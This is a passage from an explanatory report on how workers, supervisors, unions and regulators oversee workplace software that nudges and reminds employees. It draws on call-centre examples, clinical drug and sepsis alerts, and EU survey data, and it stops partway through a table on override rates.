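# Human oversight of workplace AI that nudges and reminds employees: who does it and whether it works

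## How AI systems prompt workers, and what it means to oversee them

Many employers use software that follows work as it happens and suggests what staff should do next. It might send a call-centre agent a message about her pace or remind a nurse that a blood test is due. In this report, a prompt is any such message from the software to a worker, not the text a person types into a chatbot. Human oversight means the arrangements that let people notice when such a system is going wrong and correct or stop it. Those people include the worker who reads the message, her supervisor, the staff who run the software for the whole company, unions and other worker representatives, regulators, and courts.

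### One prompt from start to finish

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a customer service agent is explaining a refund when a small box appears at the edge of her screen for eight seconds with the message "You're speaking quickly. Try slowing down."

Before the box appeared, the telephone system recorded the call and software transcribed it, with a time stamp on every word. This data already reflects a choice, because it includes the agent's words but not the forty callers in the queue whom her supervisor mentioned that morning. The software then makes an inference from the data. A count of words per minute is close to a plain measurement, but "the customer sounds confused" is a statistical guess about a state of mind. A trigger rule compares the result with a threshold, say 170 words a minute for at least 20 seconds, and allows no more than one prompt every two minutes. Someone chose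 the figure of 170, and it may simply be the vendor's default.

When the prompt appears, the software logs the agent's response. If she slows down, it records that she followed the prompt. If she clicks the box away, or carries on because the customer is in a hurry, it records an override. An override is a worker's or supervisor's decision not to follow a prompt, or to reverse what the system recorded. The log includes the agent's reasons only if someone designed a field for them.

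A supervisor may then use the log in a coaching talk. The employer may turn it into a score ("followed 64% of pace prompts") that is listed with the agent's call times and customer ratings. The vendor may use it to retrain the model, on the assumption that followed prompts were good and dismissed ones were bad. Scoring makes the log unreliable for retraining. If agents follow doubtful prompts to protect their scores, retraining will treat those prompts as good, and the next version of the model will get better at producing prompts that people accept under pressure.

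Trade unions report that the listening part of this loop is already common. Giulio Romani of the European Trade Union Confederation told a European Parliament hearing that AI now monitors call-centre workers' tone of voice, as the Cypriot outlet Politis reported in *«Εκτός ελέγχου» η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη στους χώρους εργασίας*. Romani was advocating new legislation, and his testimony doesn't indicate how many call centres do this.

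### Nudges, reminders and the software behind them

The message about pace is a nudge, a prompt meant to steer behaviour while leaving the worker formally free to decline. A reminder is a prompt about a task the worker already has to do, like the nurse's blood test. The term nudge comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's book *Nudge*, which applied behavioural economics to public policy. They used it for a change in how people's choices are presented that predictably shifts behaviour "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". Their well-known example is a canteen that puts the salad first in the buffet. Nyman's *The Birth of AI-driven Nudges* (2023) traces the idea into management, where it has come to mean software that steers workers through targeted recommendations "without using rewards or sanctions".

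Nudges and reminders are tools of algorithmic management, which is software that wholly or partly does a manager's work of instructing, monitoring or evaluating staff. This software need not use AI. The nurse's reminder can run on a simple rule that displays the message if the record shows a dose at eight and no blood level by two. Reminders about breaks, deadlines and empty form fields mostly work the same way.

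In machine learning, a program derives its rule from examples instead of following one that somebody wrote. Systems use it when the input is speech, video or free text, or when the output is a forecast. Transcribing a call and spotting a phone in a driver's hand both require a learned model, as do many estimates of a patient's risk of getting worse. Many systems combine learned models with fixed rules. In the call-centre case, a learned model produces the transcript and a fixed threshold decides whether the box appears.

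The difference between fixed rules and learned models affects how people can check a system. Anyone can read a fixed rule and dispute it, but checkers have to test a learned model on real cases, and it may do worse on some accents than on others without any line of code that shows this. The difference also matters in law, because the EU's AI Act does not cover management tools that fall outside its definition of AI, as a commentary in Social Europe points out. Which of the remaining tools count as high-risk is a separate legal question.

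### Where employers use prompts

In call centres, the software analyses speech and prompts workers during the call to slow down, read out the cancellation terms or offer the upgrade. Hospital software uses the patient's record to warn a doctor about a drug interaction or a nurse about an overdue test. In lorries and vans, cameras and distance sensors trigger a tone or spoken warning when the driver follows too closely, and the fleet manager may receive the video clip. Prompts in offices and shops vary the most. A salesperson might get a note about an unanswered client, and a shop worker might get a spoken prompt through a headset.

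Burger King's owner, Restaurant Brands International, said in February 2026 that it was testing headsets with OpenAI technology in 500 US restaurants (Durbin, *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets*, 2026). A voice called Patty explains to staff how to make menu items and warns the manager when the drink machine is low on Diet Coke. The software can also track when employees say "welcome", "please" and "thank you", and share that with managers. Deseret News (2026) reports that it starts when a customer pulls into the drive-through and stops when the exchange ends.

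Burger King told the Associated Press that the aim was coaching and "not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts". The Jerusalem Post, citing the BBC, describes a friendliness assessment for each location and a plan to reach 7,000 North American restaurants by the end of 2026. Thibault Roux, the company's chief digital officer, said it had gathered input from franchise owners and customers on what counts as friendly. Verdict Foodservice, which relays his remarks, mentions no input from the staff who wear the headsets.

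All of this is the company's own description of a trial, but it does establish that a large employer collects speech at work, uses it to infer how courteous workers are, and gives the results to managers for coaching. Some of the steering may therefore come from a manager at the end of a shift rather than from the headset.

It is harder to say how common such systems are. The nearest recent figures come from a Flash Eurobarometer, one of the EU's regular opinion polls, which surveyed small and medium-sized companies and "mid-caps", the next size up. The results, published on 14 October 2026, show that 42 per cent of these companies already use AI or algorithmic management and a further 21 per cent plan to (EUbusiness, *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI*, 2026). The breakdown by purpose covers only the companies that already use the tools (The Brussels Times, *EU firms embrace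 AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters*). Of those, 47 per cent use them for customer service and client relations, 36 per cent to monitor performance and productivity, and 30 per cent for logistics, planning and staff scheduling. This implies that roughly 15 per cent of all the companies surveyed monitor performance this way (36 per cent of 42 per cent). Most users described their use as limited and experimental.

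These numbers are only a rough guide to prompting. They combine AI with algorithmic management, so a bakery with a chatbot on its website may well count, whereas the OECD's employer survey asked specifically about algorithmic management. They also leave out the largest employers. The definition used includes systems "powered by AI or not" (dpa-AFX, *EU Survey Highlights Growing Use Of AI In European Companies*, 2026). That is sensible for studying management, but it makes the 42 per cent a poor measure of AI.

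Three-quarters of the companies believe that AI and algorithmic management will improve job quality, yet 49 per cent do not trust such systems for decisions about their workforce. The European Commission's *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025) reports that 30 per cent of workers use AI tools and describes their experiences as largely positive, but it also warns that monitoring and management technologies can increase stress. Social Europe's commentary cites a Eurofound study that associates algorithmic performance monitoring with more job strain and exhaustion. This association does not show which causes the other, since workplaces already under strain may be the ones that buy monitoring software.

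In the Eurobarometer, 90 per cent of companies said that people take the decisions. The survey put full automation at only 2 per cent. EUbusiness describes this as a share of decisions, but dpa-AFX may mean a share of companies.

### Why prompts are hard to oversee

An employer could truthfully count the call-centre agent among the decision-makers, because she decides whether to slow down. This is a large part of why prompts attract so little scrutiny. A dismissed worker has a grievance, a letter and a decision to appeal against. But if a bad prompt leads an agent to speak too slowly to a customer in a hurry, hardly anyone would file a complaint, and the employer could answer any complaint by saying that the message was only advice.

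The number of prompts can also make it impractical for a supervisor to review each one. If each call-center agent on a team of fifteen takes 50 calls a day and sees two prompts per call, the team receives 1,500 prompts a day. A supervisor who spent one minute on each would need 25 hours.

Checking items one by one is unpleasant even on a much smaller scale. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked the marks that an AI model had given to student answers. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or just under 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every test individually, which they found ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were small and the task was grading, so they are weak evidence of how many errors a supervisor of prompts would miss. The participants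 also had a sample solution to check against, which a supervisor judging how fast a worker should explain a refund would not have.

The volume of prompts is also a problem for workers, who can develop alert fatigue, a decline in attention that sets in when people receive many irrelevant prompts. Some vendors and consultants see a high volume as a benefit. For example, a McKinsey article that Nyman quotes recommends AI coaching systems that deliver their nudges "with intelligent, deliberate repetition".

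*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) repeats an irony noted by earlier critics of human oversight. Companies buy these systems because they expect software to do better than fallible people, then appoint the same people to supervise it. The software prompts the agent because she supposedly misjudges her own pace, yet she is also the first person relied on to notice when the software gets it wrong.

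All this assumes that the agent is free to dismiss prompts, but her employer can take away that freedom without changing anything on her screen. Suppose the employer starts to log dismissals, then adds the rate to a monthly scorecard, then asks supervisors to speak to anyone who dismisses more than one prompt in five. The message is still worded as advice ("Try slowing down"), but it is now effectively an instruction. The agent can dismiss only so many prompts before a supervisor steps in, so she would be wise to save her dismissals. She even has a reason to follow prompts she believes are wrong, because dismissing a bad prompt counts against her, while most of the harm from following it falls on the customer.

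By the definitions above, a prompt is no longer a nudge once the employer scores refusals and acts on the score. A scorecard that feeds into pay changes economic incentives, which Thaler and Sunstein's definition rules out, and a talk with the supervisor is at least a mild sanction. This argument from incentives doesn't show how often employers score refusals. Whether Burger King's courtesy data is coaching or surveillance depends on what managers do with it, which nobody can find out by inspecting the headset.

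### Who can oversee a prompt, and what they need

Five layers of people have some chance of catching a bad prompt or a bad system.

| Layer | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | The prompt and the situation it refers to | Whether to follow this prompt |
| Supervisor | The team's logs, scores and complaints | The record, its consequences for the worker, sometimes local settings |
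| Central team | Prompts and responses across all sites | Thresholds, models, whether the system runs at all |
| Worker representatives | What members report and what the employer discloses | The terms of use, through consultation or bargaining |
| Regulators and courts | Documents, complaints, evidence in a case | Legal duties, penalties, orders to stop |

A union or a works council may represent workers. A works council is an elected body of employees with legal rights to information, consultation or consent. EU law also distinguishes the provider, which supplies an AI system, from the deployer, which uses it and is here the employer. A central team at the employer may find that only the provider can change the model.

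Workers and central teams differ in what they know, what they can change, and when they are present. The agent knows that this customer asked her to hurry, but she cannot change the prompt's threshold. The central team can change it for ten thousand agents, but it sees only a row in a database. Faas and colleagues distinguish oversight during design, while the system is running, and at later inspection. Only the worker is reliably present while the prompt is on the screen.

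Sterz and colleagues offer a test that applies to a person in any of these layers. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they identify four conditions a person must meet to do so reliably.

- **Causal power:** the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A mere observer has none. Nor does someone with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a report that nobody considers.
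- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and to know what would avert it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- **Self-control:** the person can choose a course of action and carry it through. Their example of failure is a job watching over self-driving vehicles that is so dull that anybody's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk.

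*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* claims that a human overseer is effective if and only if all four conditions hold, so having more of one cannot make up for lacking another. The first three together are sufficient for moral responsibility, so the paper summarizes effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

The call-centre agent does fairly poorly on this test. She has causal power over the call she is handling, but none over the system unless someone reviews the prompts she dismisses. She knows the customer's situation but not what triggered the prompt. She has to decide while talking to the customer, so she has little attention to spare. She may start with good intentions, but being scored gives her a second aim that competes with them. Her supervisor has more power but knows much less about the call.

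Taking away a person's choice also seems to affect how they see their own role. *On the Quest* is conceptual, but *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment involving a drone crash. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The experiment measured perceptions in a staged task, so it doesn't show that people without a choice are worse at oversight. But it does suggest that a worker whose employer names her as the responsible human may not feel responsible if she has no practical way to refuse.

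Even well-equipped people may trust a system too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output when other available information shows that it is wrong. Sterz and colleagues also cite studies in which people trusted a system too little and overrode accurate outputs, and others in which operators caught a system's errors. They call the overall record mixed.

The performance of each layer of oversight has to be checked, and three questions cover most of it: does the layer exist, do people use it, and does their use of it change outcomes? Suppose the agent's screen has a button marked "This prompt was wrong". Looking at the screen answers the first question. Answering the second requires counting the clicks, perhaps alongside the override rate, which is the share of prompts that workers dismiss or do not follow. The override rate is easy to misread, because a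 rate of 2 per cent could mean that the prompts are excellent or that agents are afraid to reject them. It also misses silent failures, which are faults that produce no visible error. If a reminder stops appearing, for example, the rate does not capture the fault because workers cannot dismiss a prompt they never receive.

Answering the third question requires a comparison. An employer can deliberately leave some workers or cases without prompts, as a holdout group, and check whether calls go better with prompts than without. Judging the button itself requires a further comparison, between sites where somebody acts on the reports and sites where nobody does. In the Eurobarometer, 90 per cent of companies say that people take the decisions, but that answers at most the first question.

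### What clinical alerts can stand in for

Much of the best evidence on how people respond to prompts comes from hospitals, because a hospital's electronic record can hold the alert, the clinician's response and what happened to the patient afterwards. Researchers can check whether each alert was justified and calculate the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that were warranted. If reviewers agree with 20 out of 100 warnings of a dangerous drug interaction, the value is 20 per cent. Researchers can also judge whether a doctor was right to override an alert. No such standard exists for a call-centre prompt like "Try slowing down". Somebody would first have to decide what a well-paced call is, and the employer, the customer and the agent might each decide differently.

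A clinical alert differs from a nudge that serves an employer's target mainly in whom it is about and whether the person receiving it shares its goal. The alert is about the patient, whom both doctor and hospital want to keep from harm. A prompt about a worker's pace is about the worker herself, and it may serve a goal she does not share. Nyman argues that advocates of AI nudges presume that workers and the organisation have no conflict of interest, and recalls the criticism of Uber for using nudge techniques to get drivers to work longer hours. The distinction is not always clear, since hospitals also have targets and some of their prompts concern paperwork or billing. A following-distance warning falls in between, because it protects the driver but may also count towards a score.

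Clinical findings about attention probably apply fairly well to other workplaces, since a tired nurse and a tired call-centre agent are both likely to stop reading messages that are usually irrelevant. Findings about refusal are much less safe to apply. A doctor who overrides an alert is using the professional judgement the job demands, and can write down a reason that colleagues will recognise. A high override rate among doctors is therefore weak evidence that call-centre agents whose compliance is scored would refuse prompts nearly as often.

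## What goes wrong with prompts, and who is able to notice

A prompt can be based on a misreading of the situation, as when it tells an agent to slow down for a customer who is in a hurry. It can also be based on a correct reading and still push the worker towards something that harms her, such as skipping a break to clear the queue. People can find misreadings by comparing prompts with what happened, but that comparison won't reveal a harmful aim.

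### Wrong prompts and missed prompts

A wrong prompt usually appears because the software lacks a fact the agent has, for example that the customer has a train to catch. The agent is therefore best placed to notice the mistake.

The employee is badly placed to notice a missed prompt, one that should have appeared and didn't. If she had realised she was rushing an explanation, she would hardly have needed the prompt. The customer may notice that he didn't follow the explanation, but he probably doesn't know that software was supposed to prompt her.

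Suppose a call centre handles 10,000 calls a day, and 200 of them (2 per cent) need a prompt. If the software catches 80 per cent of those 200 calls and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 9,800, it raises 160 correct flags and 980 false ones.

| | Call needed a prompt | Call did not need one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt issued | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| No prompt | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

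The software issues 1,140 prompts, of which 160 are warranted, so its positive predictive value is 14 per cent. Most prompts are unwarranted, even though the software wrongly flags only one in ten of the calls that need no prompt, because those calls outnumber the others by 49 to 1. If 10 per cent of calls needed a prompt, the same software would issue 800 warranted prompts and 900 unwarranted ones, and its positive predictive value would rise to 47 per cent.

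This software gives the right result on 8,980 of the 10,000 calls. A vendor could truthfully advertise it as 90 per cent accurate, but software that never issued a prompt would be 98 per cent accurate.

Suppose a supervisor checks 200 of the day's prompts at random. She will find that about 28 were warranted, so she can estimate the 14 per cent figure, usually to within five percentage points. But she won't find any of the 40 calls that the software missed, even if she checks all 1,140 prompts, because those calls are among the 8,860 that had no prompt. She can't infer the number of missed calls from the prompts, because she could see the same 1,140, with the same 160 warranted, if 400 calls had needed a prompt and the software had missed 240 of them.

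To find the missed calls, somebody has to listen to calls that had no prompt, and only about one in 220 of those is a miss. A reviewer who picks 100 at random has a little over a one-in-three chance of finding any. For a 95 per cent chance, she would need to pick about 640, or 64 hours of listening at six minutes a call. Starting from complaints or repeat calls would find examples more quickly, but she couldn't use them to estimate how often misses happen.

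### How researchers counted the misses of a hospital model

Hospital records let researchers count missed alerts as well as false ones. The best-known case concerns sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs and needs early treatment. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US supplier of health-record software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Staff receive an alert when the score passes a threshold.

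Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on the records of 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The researchers applied their own definition of sepsis to every stay, whether or not the model had raised an alert, so they could fill in the bottom row of the table.

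With a threshold of 6 on a scale of 0 to 100, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18 per cent. It caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases and missed 1,709, or 67 per cent. About 12 per cent of the stays with alerts therefore involved sepsis. The model added less than the 843 cases suggest, since only 183 of those patients had not received timely antibiotics.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* also reports an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hospital stay with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

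In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researcher Karandeep Singh explained the gap. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing records and dated the onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model tested this way can get credit for finding patients whom clinicians have already found. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides had used different definitions. A hospital would have needed to know about this difference to interpret Epic's figure.

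One hospital system's result isn't enough to judge how the model performed elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in outside tests of the first version ranged from 0.47 (worse than chance) to 0.83.

The 2021 numbers are also out of date, because Epic has since released a new version that hospitals can tune to their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four US health systems on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran invisibly, so the researchers could compare them on the same patients. They set each site's threshold so that the model would catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases and miss the other 40 per cent.

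| Health system | Threshold score | AUC | Share of flagged stays or visits with sepsis | Alerts per case caught within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 21 |

The new version did better than the old one on every measure at every site. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and 7 to 14 per cent of the cases it flagged were sepsis. The new one typically gave staff two to ten hours' notice. But most of its alerts were still false, and a threshold that suited Emory would have been far too high for Michigan. Epic told the researchers that 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025 and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original.

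Even this study can't count every miss, because it classifies a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient whom both the model and the staff overlooked isn't counted as a miss. Wong and colleagues also didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives.

A nurse on the ward could have told the hospital that many alerts were false, but even an attentive nurse could not have discovered that the first version was missing two-thirds of the cases. Discovering this took researchers with access to all the records and a definition of sepsis that didn't depend on the alerts.

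### Silent failures and changed conditions

Unlike a missed prompt, which is a misjudgement about one case, a silent failure can remove a whole class of prompts at once. A typical cause is a change elsewhere in the system. For example, if an update renames the field that holds blood results, a reminder rule that reads the old name may stop firing.

The new sepsis model has a known limit that looks much the same as a fault from the ward. Its scores are unreliable during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so the researchers discarded them on Epic's advice. This left 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10 per cent at Emory without any reliable score before the onset of sepsis. A nurse who sees no alert can't tell from her screen whether the model has scored the patient as low risk or has no usable score.

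Workers who know a task well may eventually notice that a reminder has stopped appearing, but they can't be relied on to do so, because it used to interrupt them and they may not miss it. A central team is more likely to notice, because it can count prompts and investigate when the number suddenly drops. Hospitals have documented cases of their own alerts stopping in this way.

Prompts can also get worse without anything breaking, because conditions have changed since the software learned its rule or somebody chose its threshold. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that alerts from the Epic model rose significantly when the pandemic began, even though the hospitals had fewer patients after cancelling planned operations. The remaining patients may well have been sicker, so the rise doesn't prove that the model had become less accurate,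 but it did give staff more alerts to deal with at a very bad time.

In a call centre, even a new refund policy that takes longer to explain could mean that the prompts no longer fit agents' calls. Experienced agents would probably notice within days. The central team would see the numbers change but might not know about the policy, so it needs the agents to tell it.

Changes in staff behaviour can also hide a decline in accuracy. If an alert leads a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, the patient may then meet the study's definition of sepsis, and the alert will look correct because of the doctor's response to it. Wong and colleagues recognised this risk and found, somewhat reassuringly, that sepsis rates hadn't changed significantly after the new model arrived. The problem is worse in a call centre that judges its prompts by whether agents followed them.

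### Too many prompts, and errors that fall on some workers

Software that looks for rare events produces many false prompts unless it is extremely precise. In the 10,000-call example, an agent who takes 50 calls a day gets five or six prompts, and on average fewer than one of them is warranted. She may go a whole day without seeing a useful one, so she could reasonably stop reading them carefully.

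An employer can reduce the number of alerts by blocking repeats. Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that silenced further alerts for eight hours after each one, and the total fell substantially, but most of the remaining alerts were still false. Raising the threshold for an alert would remove more false ones but miss more real cases. Workers can judge better than anyone whether there are too many alerts to manage, but each worker sees only her own screen and may blame herself when her attention fades. A central team can use override rates, which hospitals have measured in detail, to see that the problem is widespread.

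Averages can also hide errors that fall mostly on a few people. Speech software may transcribe an accent badly because its developers trained it on few speakers who have it. A pace rule may treat a stammer as hesitation. A reminder that assumes daytime laboratory hours may be wrong on every night shift. Suppose 10 per cent of the agents in the worked example have an accent the software handles badly, and it wrongly flags 30 per cent of their calls that need no prompt. If the figure for everyone else is 7.8 per cent, the overall rate is still 10 per cent, even though the agents with that accent get wrong prompts almost four times as often as their colleagues.

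An affected agent knows that she gets a lot of bad prompts, but not that her neighbour gets few. A union representative who hears from several agents could spot the pattern. The central team could measure it by splitting the error rate by group, if it has the data. The log already includes shift times but usually not accent or disability, and workers may have good reasons for not wanting their employer to record those.

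The sepsis researchers split their results by age, sex, race and ethnicity. The model's performance closely followed how common sepsis was in each group, and they found no other major differences between these groups. This is reassuring about a model that reads blood tests and vital signs, but it isn't evidence about speech software. The choice of groups also matters, because the model's performance varied a great deal between hospitals, which an audit of only race and sex would have missed. The researchers didn't test for differences by disability or shift.

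### Faster and more stressful work

Even correct prompts can harm the workers who follow them. Nyman cites research by Moritz Altenried on the parcel company UPS, where using AI to nudge drivers to work more effectively made their work more intense. A driver or agent who acts on every suggestion may lose the short pauses that made the pace bearable.

Occupational health researchers often explain strain as a mismatch between the demands of a job and the resources a worker has to meet them. Prompts can increase the demands by raising the pace, and can reduce the resources by limiting a worker's control over how she does the job and her contact with colleagues who might help.

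*Algorithmic management and AI-based systems as a new form of work organisation* (Martín, Jelenko and colleagues, 2025) uses this framework to review 39 publications from 2022 to 2024. The researchers, from eight national institutes in PEROSH, a European partnership for research on safety and health at work, conclude that algorithmic management increases workload and time pressure and reduces workers' control and social contact. They connect this with stress, burnout, anxiety and accidents. However, the review covers algorithmic management in general, and some of its studies concern platform work such as food delivery. A courier whose app also decides whether he gets any work is in a much weaker position than a salaried nurse who gets reminders on a screen.

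The largest recent survey found much weaker links. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports on telephone interviews with 70,316 people across the EU, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre commissioned in late 2024 and early 2025. Ten per cent of workers said they had to follow automated instructions to do their work, and 5 per cent said a device set their pace. These two questions are closer to prompting than most survey questions are, although an instruction that a worker must follow is not a nudge.

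The researchers grouped automated instructions with automatic scheduling and task allocation as "algorithmic direction". Its correlation with stress was 0.03, which means it accounts for less than 0.1% of the variation in stress. Its correlation with autonomy was −0.04. Automated evaluation, which includes rankings and points, had essentially no correlation with stress.

Combinations of practices look worse. About 2 per cent of workers were subject to physical monitoring, monitoring of their computer activity, algorithmic direction and automated evaluation all at once. They reported stress about a fifth of a standard deviation above average and autonomy about a quarter of a standard deviation below. Conditions were also worse than average for workers who had both physical monitoring and algorithmic direction, a combination typical of transport and industry, but not for office workers whose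 software tracked and rated their computer activity.

Nearly all of these findings are correlations. The workers under all four practices also earned much less than average, and algorithmic direction was more common among people who worked at night. Low pay and night shifts could explain much of their stress. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues say their analysis can't establish causes and had yet to account for differences between sectors and occupations. The Eurofound finding on monitoring and strain has the same weakness. An EU-wide average could also hide serious harm in particular workplaces. Call-centre workers, for example, reported more forms of algorithmic management than the average employee, but the survey reached only 69 of them.

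Workers feel the strain from prompts first. A supervisor may see only that calls have become shorter, and the central team may count that as a success. Someone would have to compare the prompt data with sickness absence and resignations to see the harm to workers, and another department often holds those figures.

### Prompts that serve the employer against the worker

Thaler and Sunstein wrote that a nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves", and that people should be able to avoid it easily and without losing much. Nyman argues that these conditions become hard to meet when an employer does the nudging.

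Without rewards or sanctions, a nudge can be just help only if the worker already wants the result and something about her situation is getting in the way, such as a confusing screen or too many targets. Advocates of AI nudges therefore have to presume that workers' and employers' interests don't conflict. Older management theories didn't presume this. Frederick Taylor, the engineer who founded scientific management in the early twentieth century, thought that managers had to bring the two sides' interests into line, and he tried to do it through pay.

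Defenders of nudges can reply that a manipulative nudge fails Thaler and Sunstein's conditions and so isn't a nudge, but the worker gets the same message whatever it's called. A better reply is that employers should use nudges only where their interests and their workers' coincide, and there are plenty of such cases. A lorry driver and his employer both want him to avoid hitting the car in front, and a nurse is usually glad to be reminded of a test she might have forgotten.

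So the presumption is true of some prompts and false of others, and it can be true of a prompt in one situation and false in another. A following-distance warning is much less help to a driver whose delivery schedule leaves him no time to keep his distance. Nyman's paper analyses how people argue for AI nudges, not how companies use them, so it can't show how often interests conflict. A practical test would be to ask whether workers would leave the prompt on if they could turn it off and nobody was keeping track.

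Accuracy checks can't replace that test. Suppose an employer sets the software to prompt agents whenever a call passes five minutes, then lowers the limit to four. The software can time calls perfectly, prompting agents on every call that passes the limit and on no others. An auditor would find a positive predictive value of 100 per cent, but the agents might still be exhausted, and customers with complicated problems might be getting worse help. Better accuracy can even increase the harm when a prompt has a bad aim, because the software pursues that aim more consistently.

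Noticing a harmful aim therefore means looking at what the prompt is for. Agents can often tell from experience, and their representatives can ask the employer to state the purpose and justify the limit. The law can also ban an aim altogether. The EU, for example, bans most systems that infer workers' emotions, however accurate they are.

### Coaching data reused for discipline

An employer may collect data to help workers improve and later use it to punish them. This happens mostly because it is convenient, since a manager preparing a warning letter needs evidence and the log already has names and times. As with scored refusals, nothing changes on the worker's screen.

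The Joint Research Centre's survey suggests that automated consequences are already fairly common. Twelve per cent of EU workers said software ranked them against their colleagues, and 7 per cent said their shifts could be cancelled automatically if their rating fell too low. The survey didn't cover whether employers had first collected the data for coaching, so it can't show how often employers reuse coaching data in these ways.

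Reuse is especially unfair when the prompts are inaccurate. In the 10,000-call example, an agent with perfect judgement would follow the 14 per cent of prompts that are warranted and dismiss the other 86 per cent. A manager who didn't know how few of the prompts were warranted could easily take her record for stubbornness, while a colleague who obeyed every prompt would have a perfect score.

The worker may learn that the log has been reused only when it appears in a disciplinary meeting. The manager who asks for the data and the person who exports it know earlier, but neither has much reason to object. Worker representatives could find out before the meeting if the employer kept a record of who opened the log and why, and agreed to show it to them.

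## Workers who ignore, override or report a prompt

Workers need time and knowledge of the situation to check a prompt. For example, a nurse's screen might remind her at 2 p.m. that a patient who had a dose of a drug at 8 a.m. still needs a blood test. If she is dressing a wound, she may not have the few seconds it takes to read the reminder. If she does read it, she can tell it is wrong because she knows that a colleague took the patient's blood at 1 p.m. and the laboratory hasn't entered the result yet. A nurse who came on shift at 1:30 p.m. might not know that, and would probably take a second sample.

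Next she dismisses the reminder, if the software allows it and she won't get into trouble. The software may ask for a reason, and she picks "already done" from a menu. She may also think the rule should allow for samples on their way to the laboratory. To report that, she needs a button, a form or a phone number, and somebody who reads what she sends.

Oversight by workers can fail because they lack the time or knowledge to judge a prompt, permission to override it, or a way to report it. Hospital software logs dismissals automatically, so researchers know much more about how often doctors dismiss alerts than about whether they were right to.

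### How often doctors dismiss alerts

Doctors dismiss most warnings that two drugs may interact badly. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and put the overall override rate at 79.8 per cent, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4 to 95.7 per cent. The share of overrides that experts considered inappropriate varied even more, from 3.2 per cent in one study to over 90 per cent in another. Only five studies looked at what happened to patients. The review is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, but its override rates are consistent with a long record of earlier findings.

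In 2006 Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found only nine studies that reported override rates. Doctors in those studies overrode 49 to 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. Karen Nanji of Massachusetts General Hospital and colleagues later examined 157,483 alerts. Doctors and other prescribers overrode 82,889 of them, or 53 per cent, and about half of the overrides were appropriate, according to HealthExec's *Study: Providers override half of CDS alerts*.

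That "about half" is an overall figure, and the results differ greatly between types of alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), a review of 23 studies, gives Nanji's results by type.

| Type of alert in Nanji's study | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% |
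| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% |
| Dose or drug unsuited to kidney function | 78% | 12% |

Prescribers overrode allergy and kidney alerts almost equally often, but reviewers agreed with nearly all the allergy overrides and hardly any of the kidney ones. Someone looking only at the override rates would have missed this difference.

Judgements about whether an override was appropriate also vary between studies. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 drug-interaction alerts in primary care, of which prescribers accepted 40 per cent. Its reviewers judged 68 per cent of the 496 overrides they checked to be appropriate, compared with 12 per cent in Nanji's study, although both studies covered 2009 to 2011. The alerts may have differed, or one study's reviewers may have been stricter. Poly and colleagues report that each research team drew up its own criteria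 for an appropriate override. Reviewers within a team agreed closely, but that shows only that they applied their team's criteria consistently.

### What an override rate leaves out

Suppose a worker gets 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are warranted, and dismisses 900. She may have read every prompt and followed only the 100 warranted ones. If she had instead chosen 100 at random, she would have followed about 10 warranted prompts and 90 unwarranted ones.

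| | Careful worker: warranted | Careful worker: unwarranted | Random worker: warranted | Random worker: unwarranted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 100 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
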